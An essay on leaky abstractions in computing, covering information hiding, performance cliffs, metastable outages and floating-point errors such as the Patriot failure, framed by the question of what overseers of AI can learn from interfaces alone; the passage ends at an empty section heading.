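# Leaky abstractions in computing and what they show about overseeing AI through its interfaces

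## Layers, interfaces and the law of leaky abstractions

In computing, an abstraction is a simplified account of a system that lets users ignore how the system works underneath. Engineers build computers as a stack of these abstractions, called layers. Each layer has an interface and an implementation. The interface is the set of operations and guarantees that people and programs outside the layer rely on. The implementation is the lower-level machinery that provides them. An abstraction leaks when a detail that its interface should hide affects the user.

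In *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design*, Butler Lampson (2020) calls abstraction the most important idea in computing and describes it as a division between what a system does and how it does it. Users learn everything they need to use the system, and nothing about how it works inside. This makes the system simpler to use and leaves its builders free to change how it works.

### From a spreadsheet cell to a transistor

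Suppose someone types 0.1 into a cell of a household budget and clicks "save". The person sees a grid and a file name. The application hides the file format, which can be elaborate. The programmer Joel Spolsky, on the website Joel on Software, described the Excel workbooks of 1997 to 2003 as "file systems inside a single file".

The programmer who wrote the save command used a programming language, in which the budget is a collection of named objects. Other software translates the program into instructions for the processor and finds room in memory for the objects, so the programmer can ignore both jobs. *Managed Information* (2020), a paper on software design, notes that the software that runs Java programs presents memory as a graph of objects that point to one another, while the processor's instructions treat it as a flat array of cells.

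To reach the disk, the application calls the operating system, which manages the hardware for all programs. At this level a file is just a sequence of bytes, but as Lampson describes it, writing a single byte takes many steps. The system fetches the relevant disk blocks into memory and allocates new ones if the file needs them. It then changes the byte in memory, the only step the application can see, and later copies the changed blocks back to the disk. An application that reads the byte back immediately gets the new value because the system uses the copy in memory if there is one, so reading back doesn't show whether the new value has reached the disk. A power cut at the wrong moment can lose a number that looked saved, unless the application had already told the system to finish the copying.

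The application and the operating system both run as processor instructions. The instruction set architecture (ISA), such as Intel's x86, is the interface between software and processor. It defines what each instruction does to memory and to the registers, a small set of storage slots inside the processor. Because of the ISA, programmers can ignore the microarchitecture, the processor's internal design. Arm, a processor design company, lists pipeline length and levels of cache among the things a microarchitecture determines. A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data. When an instruction stores the 0.1, the value usually goes into a cache and reaches main memory later, but the program's results are the same either way. Only the timing differs, but the difference is large. According to a slide deck on the Computing Community Consortium's blog, microarchitecture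 has improved performance more than a hundredfold.

The processor's designers also ignore some detail when they treat each wire as carrying a 0 or a 1, since its voltage can take any value in a range. Lampson's example of a full stack, for 2020, runs from Gmail down through the Chrome browser, Windows 10, the x86 ISA and an AMD processor to transistors and electrons.

The separation of ISA from microarchitecture goes back to a commercial problem at IBM. *Architecture of the IBM System/360* (Amdahl, Blaauw and Brooks, 1964) described six models of computer with a fifty-fold range in performance, all of which had to run the same programs. The smallest moved data 8 bits at a time and the largest 64. The designers used "architecture" to mean the machine as a programmer sees it, as distinct from the physical machine an engineer sees. One interface could cover both slow and fast machines only because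 it left out timing. A valid program would run on any model with enough storage and the right devices, provided that its logic did not depend implicitly on how long it took to execute.

### Hiding decisions, and what shows through

Programmers face the same choice inside a single program, which they divide into modules that different people can write separately. David Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways of dividing one small program. The program takes lines of text, makes every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. It would print the made-up line "save the file" as "file save the", "save the file" and "the file save".

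The conventional division followed a flowchart, with separate modules to read, rotate, sort and print the lines, all working directly on shared tables in memory. In Parnas's alternative, each module hid a design decision from the rest. Only one module contained the details of how lines were stored in memory, and the others called its functions to get characters. Parnas then went through decisions that were likely to change, such as packing four characters into each word of memory. Changing the packing meant changing every module in the flowchart division but only one in the alternative.

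Parnas also claimed that teams could start independent work sooner and that a reader could understand one module without studying the others. He called the second claim his "subjective judgment", and his evidence in general was thin, since it came from a program that a good programmer could write in a week or two. The argument has lasted because the example makes the mechanism so plain. Hiding information took practice even for Parnas, who saw in hindsight that he had specified too much in his rotation module. He had fixed the order of the rotations, which ruled out a version that produced them in alphabetical order from the start.

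He also warned that the many calls between small modules could slow the program, and proposed a tool that would insert the routines straight into the final code. Gregor Kiczales (1994), in a talk at the programming conference OOPSLA, argued that the speed problem was more fundamental. Kiczales had helped to design CLOS, an object system for the language Lisp, and had written an implementation of it. Ten or twenty pages of code would have been enough to make it work, but his implementation ran to 350 because it also had to be fast.

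His example was a spreadsheet. A window system, the software that manages windows on a screen, provides boxes that people can click and type in, and a spreadsheet is a grid of such boxes. A programmer who goes only by the interface should therefore open one window per cell. The example in his talk used 100 windows, and a version in the University of Washington lecture notes *Open implementation or, "clients know best"* has 100 rows of 100 cells. The code is short and correct, but it may run so slowly that nobody can use it. The window system's developer had to choose between heavy windows, which each store a lot of information about themselves, and light ones, which take advantage of a regular layout. Developers almost always choose heavy windows, which work well for a program that opens ten.

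Kiczales called this sort of choice a mapping dilemma. Whatever the implementer decides will suit some users badly, and they can't change the decision through the interface. They may not even know it was made. Dourish (1995), in *Developing a Reflective Model of Collaborative Systems*, pointed out that programmers notice a hidden choice only indirectly, for example through its effect on performance. They then work around it. The spreadsheet programmer opens one big window and draws the grid lines by hand, which amounts to writing a second window system inside the first. Others rewrite their code until the data is laid out in memory in a way that suits the hidden implementation, which Kiczales called "coding between the lines". He reported that one large database vendor, which he did not name, attributed 35% of its code to conflicts like these.

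Parnas's tool would not have helped here. It can remove the overhead of a call, but it cannot pick the right kind of window without knowing how the program above will use it, and the interface gives no way to pass that information down. Kiczales proposed passing it through a second interface, separate from the ordinary one. In *Open Implementation Design Guidelines*, Kiczales, Lamping and colleagues (1997) applied this idea to a module that stores sets of items. One existing library offered eleven variants of a set, each suited to a different pattern of use. In one of their designs, a programmer who creates a set can add a hint about its size and which operations will be frequent, and the module picks a variant. Most of the implementation stays hidden, but a programmer who describes the program wrongly may get a variant that is worse than the default.

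### The law of leaky abstractions

In *The Law of Leaky Abstractions*, Spolsky (2002) turned complaints of this sort into a general law: "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." The main example was the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which carries web pages and email across the internet. TCP runs on top of the Internet Protocol (IP), which sends data in small packets with no guarantees, so packets can vanish, arrive damaged or arrive in the wrong order.

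TCP makes a reliable channel out of this. The sender numbers the data, and the receiver acknowledges whatever arrives intact. The sender retransmits anything that goes unacknowledged, and the receiver puts the pieces back in order. The application at either end gets a clean stream of data with no sign of the repairs. But if the cable is cut, as in Spolsky's example, no amount of retransmission gets the message across. If the network is merely overloaded, everything arrives, but slowly. TCP converts most of the network's unreliability into delay rather than removing it.

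Many of Spolsky's other cases also concern speed, such as large arrays and database queries whose running time depends on a hidden order of work, but one concerns lost email. Some organisations keep users' folders on a remote server and let users forward their email by placing a small file in the folder. When such a server went down while mail was arriving, the mail system found no forwarding file, so it did not forward the mail and a few messages disappeared. The mail system could not distinguish a failure in a lower layer from a user who had never asked for forwarding.

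Spolsky concluded that abstractions "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning". A programmer who has learned only the top layer works quickly until an abstraction leaks, and then does not know what has gone wrong. Better tools can therefore make it harder to become a competent programmer, because they add layers to learn. Kluck and Vermeer (2017), in *Leaky Abstraction In Online Experimentation Platforms*, applied the law to software that lets staff at web companies run controlled experiments without worrying about sampling or randomisation. They argued that the well-known pitfalls of these platforms follow from the law, and that better platform design would not remove them.

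That is a strong claim to rest on a law that generalises from examples. The qualifiers "non-trivial" and "to some degree" also make the law very hard to refute. Lampson's similar but milder view is that leaks are generally unavoidable and not necessarily bad, and that a designer should sometimes expose an internal detail on purpose so that programs can run fast. A more practical problem is that "leak" covers failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

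### Four kinds of leak

An interface may leave out something that matters to its user, usually speed. Lampson notes that specifications often contain little about running time, and that an application can suddenly become much slower when someone changes the code beneath it. The slower code still meets the specification, which didn't cover speed. Kiczales compared the situation to the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which fell in the wind in November 1940. Its engineers had worked with a model of structures that ignored how they move. Users tend to notice omissions about speed, because they feel the delay.

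Sometimes users misunderstand what an interface guarantees. The processor that receives the 0.1 from the spreadsheet normally stores the nearest available binary fraction, which is not exactly one tenth. This follows the documented rules of computer arithmetic but surprises people who expect the rules they learned at school. Professional programmers make the same sort of mistake. Lampson describes a Windows 3 application, with perhaps 10 million users, that in one place passed a routine the address of some leftover memory instead of a piece of text. The routine altered that memory and no one noticed, so the application worked for years by relying on behaviour that no interface guaranteed. Windows 95 protected memory more strictly, which made the application crash, and the fix was a special check in Windows for that one call in that one application.

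An implementation can be correct, in the sense that the specification allows all its visible behaviour, and still leak secrets. Timing, power consumption, sound and the contents of a cache mostly fall outside the specification, so they can vary with a password or an encryption key while the user sees only correct output. Engineers call such a route a side channel. The Computing Community Consortium's slide deck cites Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that researchers disclosed in 2018, as cases where a computer leaks protected information through timing while fully obeying an architecture that doesn't specify timing. IBM's decision to leave time out of the interface let one program run on six machines, but it also meant that a timing leak broke no rule of the ISA.

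Finally, the hardware may fail to meet its specification. A worn or badly made circuit can return a wrong sum without raising an error. In 1964, Amdahl and colleagues already considered thorough built-in checking for malfunctions imperative. If the checks miss a fault, the wrong sum looks like any other number, and only someone who can get the right answer independently can detect the error.

People who oversee AI systems often work from the top layer too. In this interface-only oversight, they see the system's inputs, its outputs, and any explanations and reports it produces, but they do not examine its internals. Lampson compares software modules to business firms and gives three reasons an outsider sometimes has to look inside either one: the outsider cannot understand the specification, the specification is incomplete, or the outsider doubts that the inside meets it. Someone saving a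 household budget file usually doesn't need to look, because engineers have spent decades testing the layers below against written interfaces. What can a supervisor know from the top layer alone when an AI system keeps a company's accounts or writes its software?

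## Performance cliffs

A supervisor who checks only a program's results can't tell how close it is to becoming too slow to use. Kiczales's spreadsheet of separate windows was correct but failed because it was too slow. Architect Elevator, a website about software architecture, notes that performance problems pass up through the layers much as errors do. They also tend to arrive suddenly. A program gets slightly more data or traffic than the day before and takes ten times as long, which engineers call a performance cliff.

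### Reading a table by rows and by columns

A hypothetical program adds up the 100 million whole numbers in a table with 20,000 rows and 5,000 columns. It can go row by row or column by column, and the total is the same either way.

The running time is very different. Suppose each number takes up 8 bytes and the rows sit one after another in memory. The processor fetches data from main memory in cache lines, which are 64-byte blocks that each hold eight neighbouring numbers. Suppose also that reading a number takes 1 nanosecond (ns, a billionth of a second) if it is already in the cache (a hit) and 100 ns if it isn't (a miss). To keep things simple, this processor never fetches lines in advance.

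Along a row, the first number in each line misses and the next seven hit. Eight reads take 100 + 7 × 1 = 107 ns, or about 13 ns each. Down a column, each number is 40,000 bytes from the last, so every read needs a different line. The processor fetches eight numbers and uses one. By the time the program reaches the next column and needs the neighbours, the cache has discarded them to make room for other lines, so every read takes 100 ns. The program needs about 1.3 seconds by rows and 10 seconds by columns. (An attacker who can time reads can use the same gap between hits and misses to learn secrets, as Spectre and Meltdown did.)

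The column version is slow only because the cache is too small for it. Reading down one column touches one cache line per row. Suppose the cache has room for 16,384 lines, or 1 megabyte, and discards the least recently used line when it is full. If the table had 16,384 rows, every line from the first column would still be in the cache when the program started on the second. Every read in the next seven columns would be a hit, and the average would be 13 ns again.

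With one more row, the cache has to discard the line for row 1 to make room for the last line of the first column. The second column starts with row 1, so that read misses, and fetching the line again pushes out row 2 just before the program needs it. This repeats down the column, so every read misses and the average read time rises from 13 ns to 100 ns. Real processors make the slowdown less abrupt because they have several caches of different sizes and fetch lines early when they detect a regular pattern, but a program can still slow down sharply as its data outgrows each cache.

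Performance drops even further when main memory runs out. The operating system lets programs use more memory than the computer has by keeping part of it on disk, in blocks called pages. Reading from a page that is on disk causes a page fault, and the program waits while the system fetches the page. Spolsky's array traversal example on Joel on Software was about these faults. Suppose a page holds 512 numbers, a fault takes 100,000 ns, and the computer has only 50 megabytes to spare for this 800-megabyte table. Summing by rows causes a fault on one read in 512 and takes about 21 seconds. Summing by columns causes a fault on every read and takes nearly three hours, because the 20,000 numbers in a column lie on 20,000 different pages, which together need about 80 megabytes.

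Checking the totals wouldn't have revealed the problem, because they were right every time. Timing the program on a table of 10,000 rows wouldn't have helped either, because the two versions are equally fast at that size. Timing it at several sizes would have given a useful warning, as would comparing the amount of data in use with the sizes of the cache and main memory. Processors can count cache misses and operating systems can count page faults, so an engineer with access to the machine can see the cause directly.

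### Two queries with the same answer

In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, a programmer describes the rows they want, and the database's query planner selects a method for finding them. Spolsky reported that some queries run thousands of times slower than logically equivalent ones. On some databases, a query with the conditions a = b and b = c became much faster when the programmer added a = c, which follows from the other two and can't change the answer.

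For example, a hypothetical factory has a list of 1,000 sensors that need repair, a list of 1,000 outdoor sensors, and a table with 10,000 readings from each sensor. Only one sensor is on both lists. An engineer asks for all readings from outdoor sensors that need repair. The query requires the sensor number on the repair list (a) to equal the one in the readings (b), and b to equal the one on the outdoor list (c).

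If the planner starts by matching the repair list to the readings, it produces 10 million rows and discards all but 10,000. Matching the outdoor list to the readings first is just as bad. Comparing the two lists first leaves a single sensor, and an index, like the one in a book, leads straight to its 10,000 readings. But a simple planner considers only the matches written in the query, and this query doesn't compare the two lists directly. Adding the redundant condition a = c lets the planner compare them first. Many newer planners add this condition automatically.

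The sudden change comes from how planners choose. A planner uses stored statistics about the data to estimate how many rows each step will produce, then picks the plan it estimates will take the least work. As a table grows or its statistics go out of date, these estimates can shift enough for the planner to switch plans. A query that took a second on Monday may then take an hour on Tuesday, even though it returns the same rows. Most databases can display the plan and compare the estimated number of rows with the actual number. A large gap between the two is a warning that the planner may choose a bad plan next time.

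### Small changes that distort measurements

Timing a program is an imperfect safeguard, because the result can also depend on hidden details. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) tested whether gcc, a compiler that translates source code into processor instructions, produced faster programs at optimisation level O3 than at O2. They ran 12 programs from a standard benchmark suite on two kinds of processor, with some further tests on a simulated one. For each program they divided the running time at O2 by the running time at O3, so a ratio above 1 meant that O3 helped.

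They then varied two things that shouldn't have mattered. One was link order, the order in which a tool called the linker joins a program's separately compiled pieces. The other was the total size of the environment variables, settings that the operating system passes to every program. They changed this by lengthening a variable that none of the programs used.

For the program perlbench, the ratio ranged from 0.92 to 1.10 across 33 link orders, so O3 could look like a clear loss or a clear gain. Changing the size of the environment moved the ratio between 0.91 and 1.07, with no steady trend. On the main test machine, link order alone could change whether O3 appeared to help or hurt for five of the 12 programs. Most effects were smaller. The median gap between the best and worst link orders was 0.02 on that machine, though it was 0.08 on the older one.

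The environment variables sit in memory next to the stack, where a program keeps its temporary values. Lengthening a variable shifts the whole stack, which changes how those values line up with cache lines and other structures in the processor. When Mytkowicz and colleagues fixed the stack at one address, the effect disappeared for every program except perlbench, which also copies the environment into another area of memory. They couldn't fully trace the cause. A hardware counter of delayed memory reads rose tenfold between perlbench's fastest and slowest setups, but the processor couldn't identify which reads were delayed.

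Repeating the measurement didn't help, because five runs with the same setup all had the same bias and so agreed closely with one another. Averaging over all 12 programs didn't remove the bias either, since the average still varied by 7% across 66 setups. Of 88 papers with experimental sections from four leading conferences, none dealt with the problem adequately, and the median speedup they reported was 10%. Accidents of memory layout could have produced many gains of that size, though this doesn't show that those papers were wrong. The remedy was to vary the irrelevant details on purpose. Across 484 setups, O3 made perlbench 0.7% faster, give or take 0.3 percentage points.

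### One rule at Cloudflare

Cloudflare relays web traffic for its customers' sites and filters out attacks with a firewall. On 2 July 2019 its engineers added a firewall rule, and within minutes the company had lost 80% of its traffic. Visitors to its customers' sites saw an error page. The outage lasted 27 minutes. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) is the company's own account of it.

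The rule was a regular expression, a pattern that describes the text to look for. Its slow part matched any two runs of characters in a row, followed by an equals sign and a third run. The matching software tried one way of dividing the text between the first two runs. If it didn't find an equals sign next, it went back and tried another. The number of possible divisions grows much faster than the length of the text. Graham-Cumming counted 23 steps to match "x=x" and 555 steps with twenty x's after the equals sign. With twenty x's and no equals sign, the software took 4,067 steps to find that nothing matched.

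The answer was still correct, so Cloudflare's tests did not catch the problem. They sent the firewall a huge collection of requests and checked that it blocked the attacks and let the rest through, but they did not check for excessive processor use. The new rule did not make the tests take longer to run, so their running time did not reveal the problem either. Cloudflare had planned to try the rule on live traffic without letting it block anything. This guards against wrong verdicts, but the processors still had to do all the matching.

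A useful test would have measured how the number of steps grew with the length of the text, especially for text that didn't match. A limit on processor time would have contained the damage, but Cloudflare had removed that protection from the firewall by mistake a few weeks earlier, while trying to make the firewall use less processor time. Firewall rules also skipped the staged release that Cloudflare used for other software, so the change reached the whole network in seconds.

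Cloudflare restored the protection and planned to measure the performance of every rule. It also decided to switch to matching software with a guaranteed limit on running time. Ken Thompson had already described a method in 1968 whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The switch added a guarantee about running time to an interface that had guaranteed only a correct match.

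### Overload that outlasts its cause

Cloudflare's traffic returned to normal two minutes after engineers turned the firewall off. But some systems stay overloaded after the original cause is gone, because their own response to the overload sustains it. Bronson and colleagues named these metastable failures in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021).

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can handle 300 requests per second. With a cache in front that answers 90% of requests, the service can handle 3,000. If the cache empties at that load, the database gets ten times the requests it can handle. The cache refills with answers from the database, but if they arrive after the programs waiting for them have given up, the cache may stay empty. Before the cache empties, users see fast, correct answers. The warning sign is the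 load the database would face without the cache, which users can't work out from the answers they get.

Retries can have the same effect. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026), Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues simulated a server that can process 35 requests per time step and normally gets 30. The sender resends any request that has had no reply after four steps. The server used its spare capacity to clear the queue after a small surge in demand, but after a larger one the queue kept growing even though demand had returned to 30.

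With their numbers, the cliff begins at a queue of roughly 140 requests, which means a wait of four steps. If the wait stays longer than that, every request goes out at least twice, so at least 60 requests arrive per step at a server that can process 35. The queue gets longer, and the senders add still more copies. The server wastes much of its capacity on requests it has already answered.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that the fault is a loop between parts that would each recover on their own, and that the overload earlier work blamed is a symptom. In the simulation, giving original requests priority over retries could prevent the collapse without refusing service to anyone. They also describe an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers swung up and down, which overload would not explain.

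Huang and colleagues studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, most of which they found by reading hundreds of public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. At the cloud provider Amazon Web Services, metastable failures caused at least 4 of the 15 major outages in a decade. These counts are rough because the reports often lacked detail and the researchers had to use their judgement. A 2021 post on Marc's Blog welcomed the original paper by Bronson and colleagues but argued that it overstated its novelty, since control engineers and health care researchers, among others, already knew the pattern well.

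AWS had another long outage in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to a fault in automated software that, late on 19 October, erased the network address of the database service DynamoDB. Engineers restored the address by 2:25 the next morning, but customers still couldn't reliably start new virtual servers. The software that manages AWS's physical machines holds a temporary lease on each one, and the checks that maintain the leases depend on DynamoDB. Many leases expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. When the software tried to renew them, there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue.

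AWS called this state "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for getting out of it. At 4:14 engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the managing machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28, three hours after DynamoDB had recovered. Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout, so a customer who watched only those would have seen nothing wrong. A test that expired many leases at once could have exposed the problem in advance, and AWS has since said it is building a test of this recovery process.

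In August 2026, a hidden bug in VS Code, a code editor that runs on users' own computers, prolonged an outage at GitHub, which hosts software projects. According to GitHub's explanation, quoted in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Hochstein, 2026), slow replies triggered the bug, and copies of VS Code began retrying failed requests. Traffic to one GitHub service rose from 7,000–9,000 requests per second to 70,000–100,000. GitHub's engineers couldn't update all those computers during the outage, so they blocked the requests and gradually let them back in.

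A smaller company, the newsletter service Buttondown, had a similar problem in September 2026. Its system put emails that exceeded a sending limit back in the queue with their original deadlines. In *Web app and email delays*, Duke (2026) explains that these emails kept jumping ahead of other work, and the system kept postponing them. As the backlog grew, the system automatically added workers, and the extra load on the database slowed the website too.

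The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026 fits the definition less neatly, because the underlying defect stayed in place until engineers patched it. But it shows that a long run of good results can prove little. The defect came in a July update, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026) reports that the update caused no visible trouble for more than three months. Then three ordinary conditions coincided, which Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists as planned maintenance, a shift of traffic from the Teams messaging service, and the busiest hours in North America.

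At the worst point, more than 80% of the affected servers were not responding, and servers that engineers brought back failed again under the load. Microsoft had tested the update under load before releasing it, but Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) quotes the company's admission that the tests tended to use weaker machines with fewer processor cores. The defect was worse on machines with more cores. Tests on the newer machines that measured how long tasks waited for one another would have had a better chance of finding it.

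Engineers can try to predict a performance cliff before a service reaches it. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models of queues with simulations to predict when a service becomes vulnerable. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) sketches a simpler model that predicts whether a system has metastable states at all. Both need figures from inside the system, such as how fast it works through a queue and how soon callers retry, and small errors in those figures can matter. GitHub had limits in place to protect a database that failed under heavy traffic on 26 August 2026, but it had set them about 10% too high (Hochstein, 2026, *Quick thoughts on GitHub Actions Aug 26 incident*).

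## Surprises in floating-point arithmetic

The slow programs in the previous section still got the right totals because they were adding whole numbers, which a computer handles exactly as long as they fit in the space available. For numbers with a fractional part, nearly all computers use floating-point arithmetic, which works like scientific notation in base 2. Most of these numbers don't fit, so the computer rounds them, and a program can then return a wrong answer without slowing down or showing an error message.

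### How a computer stores 0.1

A floating-point number has a sign, a significand that holds its digits, and an exponent that sets the position of the point. For example, 6.5 is +1.101 × 2², where the significand 1.101 is in binary and equals 1 + 1/2 + 1/8 = 1.625. The most common format, double precision, uses 64 bits: one for the sign, 11 for the exponent and 52 for the significand. The significand has one more bit, its first, which the computer doesn't store because it is always 1 for ordinary numbers. These 53 bits give about 16 decimal digits of precision, and the largest possible number is about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸.

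A fraction in lowest terms has a finite binary form only if its denominator is a power of 2, so one tenth does not have one. In binary it is 0.000110011001100..., repeating forever, much as one third is 0.333... in decimal. The computer keeps 53 significant bits and rounds off the rest, so it stores about 0.10000000000000000555.

By default, computers round to the nearest number the format can hold. If two numbers are equally near, the computer chooses the one whose last bit is 0, because always rounding ties upwards would bias long sums.

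Both rules apply when a program adds 0.1 and 0.2. The computer stores both numbers as slightly larger values, whose exact sum is about 0.30000000000000001665. That sum lies exactly halfway between two neighbouring doubles, roughly 0.29999999999999998890 and 0.30000000000000004441, so the computer follows the tie rule and rounds to the larger. But if the programmer types 0.3, the computer stores the smaller, because it is closer to 0.3. A test of whether 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3 therefore returns false.

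### What the standard guarantees

Until the 1980s, each manufacturer had its own arithmetic. Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023), in *Floating-point arithmetic*, recall that programmers sometimes had to add 0.5 twice instead of adding 1, and that a program could check that a number wasn't zero and still fail with a "zero divide" error when dividing by it. The IEEE 754 standard of 1985 ended this. It requires addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root to return the exact answer rounded once, which engineers call correct rounding.

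For the four arithmetic operations, it leads to a simple error bound:

fl(x op y) = (x op y)(1 + d), with |d| ≤ u

Here fl(x op y) is the computed result, op is the operation, and d is the relative error. The unit roundoff u is 2⁻⁵³ for doubles, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶.

The bound fails at the extremes of the range. If a result is too large for the format, the operation overflows and normally returns infinity. This can happen partway through a calculation even when the final answer would fit. Boldo and colleagues give the example of a right triangle with legs of 1.5 × 2⁵¹¹ and 2⁵¹². The hypotenuse fits in a double, but squaring the longer leg overflows, so the program returns infinity.

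Results closer to zero than about 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ have fewer significant bits, so multiplication and division can have a large relative error, although the absolute error is never more than about 2.5 × 10⁻³²⁴. Addition and subtraction are exact in this range. Operations with no meaningful answer, such as 0/0, return a special value called NaN ("not a number").

The bound also applies only to a single operation on the numbers as stored. It excludes the error from storing 0.1 and does not limit the error of a whole calculation.

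### Why the order of addition matters

Near 10¹⁶, consecutive doubles are 2 apart, so 10¹⁶ + 1 falls halfway between two of them. The tie rule rounds it down to 10¹⁶, so (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. The first result is completely wrong, even though the addition had a relative error of just under 10⁻¹⁶, which is within the bound, and the subtraction was exact.

This matters for any program that splits a long sum among several processor cores. Each core adds up a block of numbers, and the program then adds the subtotals. Boldo and colleagues note that if the block size depends on which cores are free, the total can change from one run to the next. This is one reason language models can give varying answers to the same prompt. Even on a single core, fast programs for multiplying matrices choose block sizes to suit the cache, so the size of the cache can change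 the last digits of the answer, even though the cache was supposed to affect only the program's timing.

### Cancellation and Rump's example

Subtracting two nearly equal numbers is risky, even though the subtraction itself is often exact, because the leading digits cancel and what remains may consist mostly of earlier rounding errors. Rump (2010) illustrates this with the equation x² + 10⁸x + 1 = 0. The formula taught in schools gives the root nearer zero as −5 × 10⁷ plus a square root that is almost exactly 5 × 10⁷. In double precision the result is −7.45 × 10⁻⁹, but the correct value is −1.00 × 10⁻⁸. Doubles near 5 × 10⁷ are 7.45 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so the subtraction could not give a closer answer. An equivalent formula, which divides 1 by the sum of two negative numbers, avoids the subtraction and gives the correct value.

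A natural way to check for such errors is to repeat the calculation with more digits and see whether the answer changes. In 1983 Rump constructed an expression that defeats this check:

f = 333.75b⁶ + a²(11a²b² − b⁶ − 121b⁴ − 2) + 5.5b⁸ + a/(2b)

With a = 77617 and b = 33096, an IBM System/370 mainframe gave 1.172603 in single precision, 1.1726039400531 in double and 1.172603940053178 in extended precision. The true value is about −0.827396, so all three results had the wrong sign.

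For these inputs, a² equals 5.5b² + 1, so the terms before the last fraction add up to exactly −2. But the largest terms are close to 8 × 10³⁶, so a computer needs about 37 digits to preserve the −2 when adding them. The three precisions had about 8, 17 and 34 digits, and in all three the large terms happened to cancel to exactly 0, leaving a/(2b), which is 1.1726.

Agreement between the three results would have been good evidence if their errors had been independent, but all three calculations lost the −2 in the same way. (The repeated timings by Mytkowicz and colleagues in the previous section similarly agreed because they shared one memory layout.) Comparing precisions can still be worthwhile. Brisebarre, de Dinechin and colleagues (2009) show in *Floating-Point Arithmetic* that the same expression on a Pentium 4 gave about 2 × 10²⁹ in single precision and 6 × 10²⁰ in double, a discrepancy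 that would reveal a problem. Rump has since found a simpler expression that consistently gives the original wrong answer on modern machines.

Brisebarre and colleagues also describe a sequence whose computed limit is wrong however many digits the computer keeps. It starts with 2 and −4, and each new term is 111 − 1130/v + 3000/(vw), where v is the previous term and w is the one before it. The exact terms approach 6. In double precision the computed terms do too at first, reaching 6.17 at term 16, but term 20 is 98.4 and term 30 is almost exactly 100. Nearly every sequence that follows this rule approaches 100. Only a precise balance between the starting values prevents this, and the slightest rounding error upsets that balance. Extra precision delays the jump but doesn't prevent it, so two careful people with different computers could agree on the wrong limit.

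### One program, several answers

The examples so far depend only on the arithmetic. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* (Monniaux, 2008) showed that the compiler and processor can also change a program's results, even when its source code stays the same. Many of the paper's examples used the x87, the floating-point unit in older Intel processors. Its 80-bit registers held numbers with more digits and a much larger range than a double. A number lost the extra digits when the compiler moved it from a register to memory as a double.

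One of his programs squared 10³⁰⁸ and then divided by 10³⁰⁸. With optimisation on, the gcc compiler kept the square in a register, where it fitted, and the program printed 10³⁰⁸. With optimisation off, the square passed through memory and became infinity, which the program then printed. Adding a statement to print the square also changed the result to infinity, even with optimisation on. A programmer who adds such a statement to find a bug, or turns off optimisation to use a debugger, may therefore be examining a different calculation from the one that failed. In another program, a number passed a check that it was not zero but was zero when tested later, although nothing in the source code had changed it.

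The x87 problem has mostly disappeared from personal computers, because 64-bit compilers use a newer unit called SSE by default. The changeover also caused confusion. A user of the programming language Objective Caml reported a bug when the language's two compilers gave slightly different results on a Mac, because one used SSE and the other used the x87.

Many processors have a fused multiply-add instruction, which computes a × b + c and rounds once instead of twice. This is usually more accurate, but if a compiler uses it for x × x − x × x, the result may not be zero. Compilers can also change results by reordering sums. Monniaux found that Intel's compiler, by default, turned a simple loop into two interleaved sums so that the processor could do two additions at once. The gcc compiler did this only if the programmer turned on an option with "unsafe" in its name.

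### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A nearby Patriot missile battery had failed to track the missile. The US General Accounting Office investigated for Congress, and its report *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to a loss of precision in the battery's computer.

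This was a fixed-point error. In fixed-point arithmetic the point stays in one place, so a small number such as 0.1 gets fewer significant digits. The Patriot's clock kept an exact count of tenths of a second as a whole number. But to predict where a Scud would appear next, the computer had to convert the count to seconds using registers of only 24 bits. GAO's figures match a value of one tenth cut off after 23 binary places, which is too small by about 0.000000095, and the error grew by that much with every tick of the clock.

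| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The relative error was always about one part in a million, so the absolute error grew as the system ran. But the radar had to search within a fixed distance of the Scud's actual position, and after about 20 hours the Scud would be outside the search area. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

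The Army had designed the Patriot to run for only a few hours at one site, and a test of that length would have shown only a small shift. Israeli forces, who attached data recorders to their Patriots, noticed the shift after eight hours of operation and reported it on 11 February. US commanders had decided against recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. The Army released corrected software on 16 February, but it did not reach Dhahran until the day after the attack. Officials did not work out how long a battery could run before it failed, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock and removed the error.

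### In defence of floating-point arithmetic

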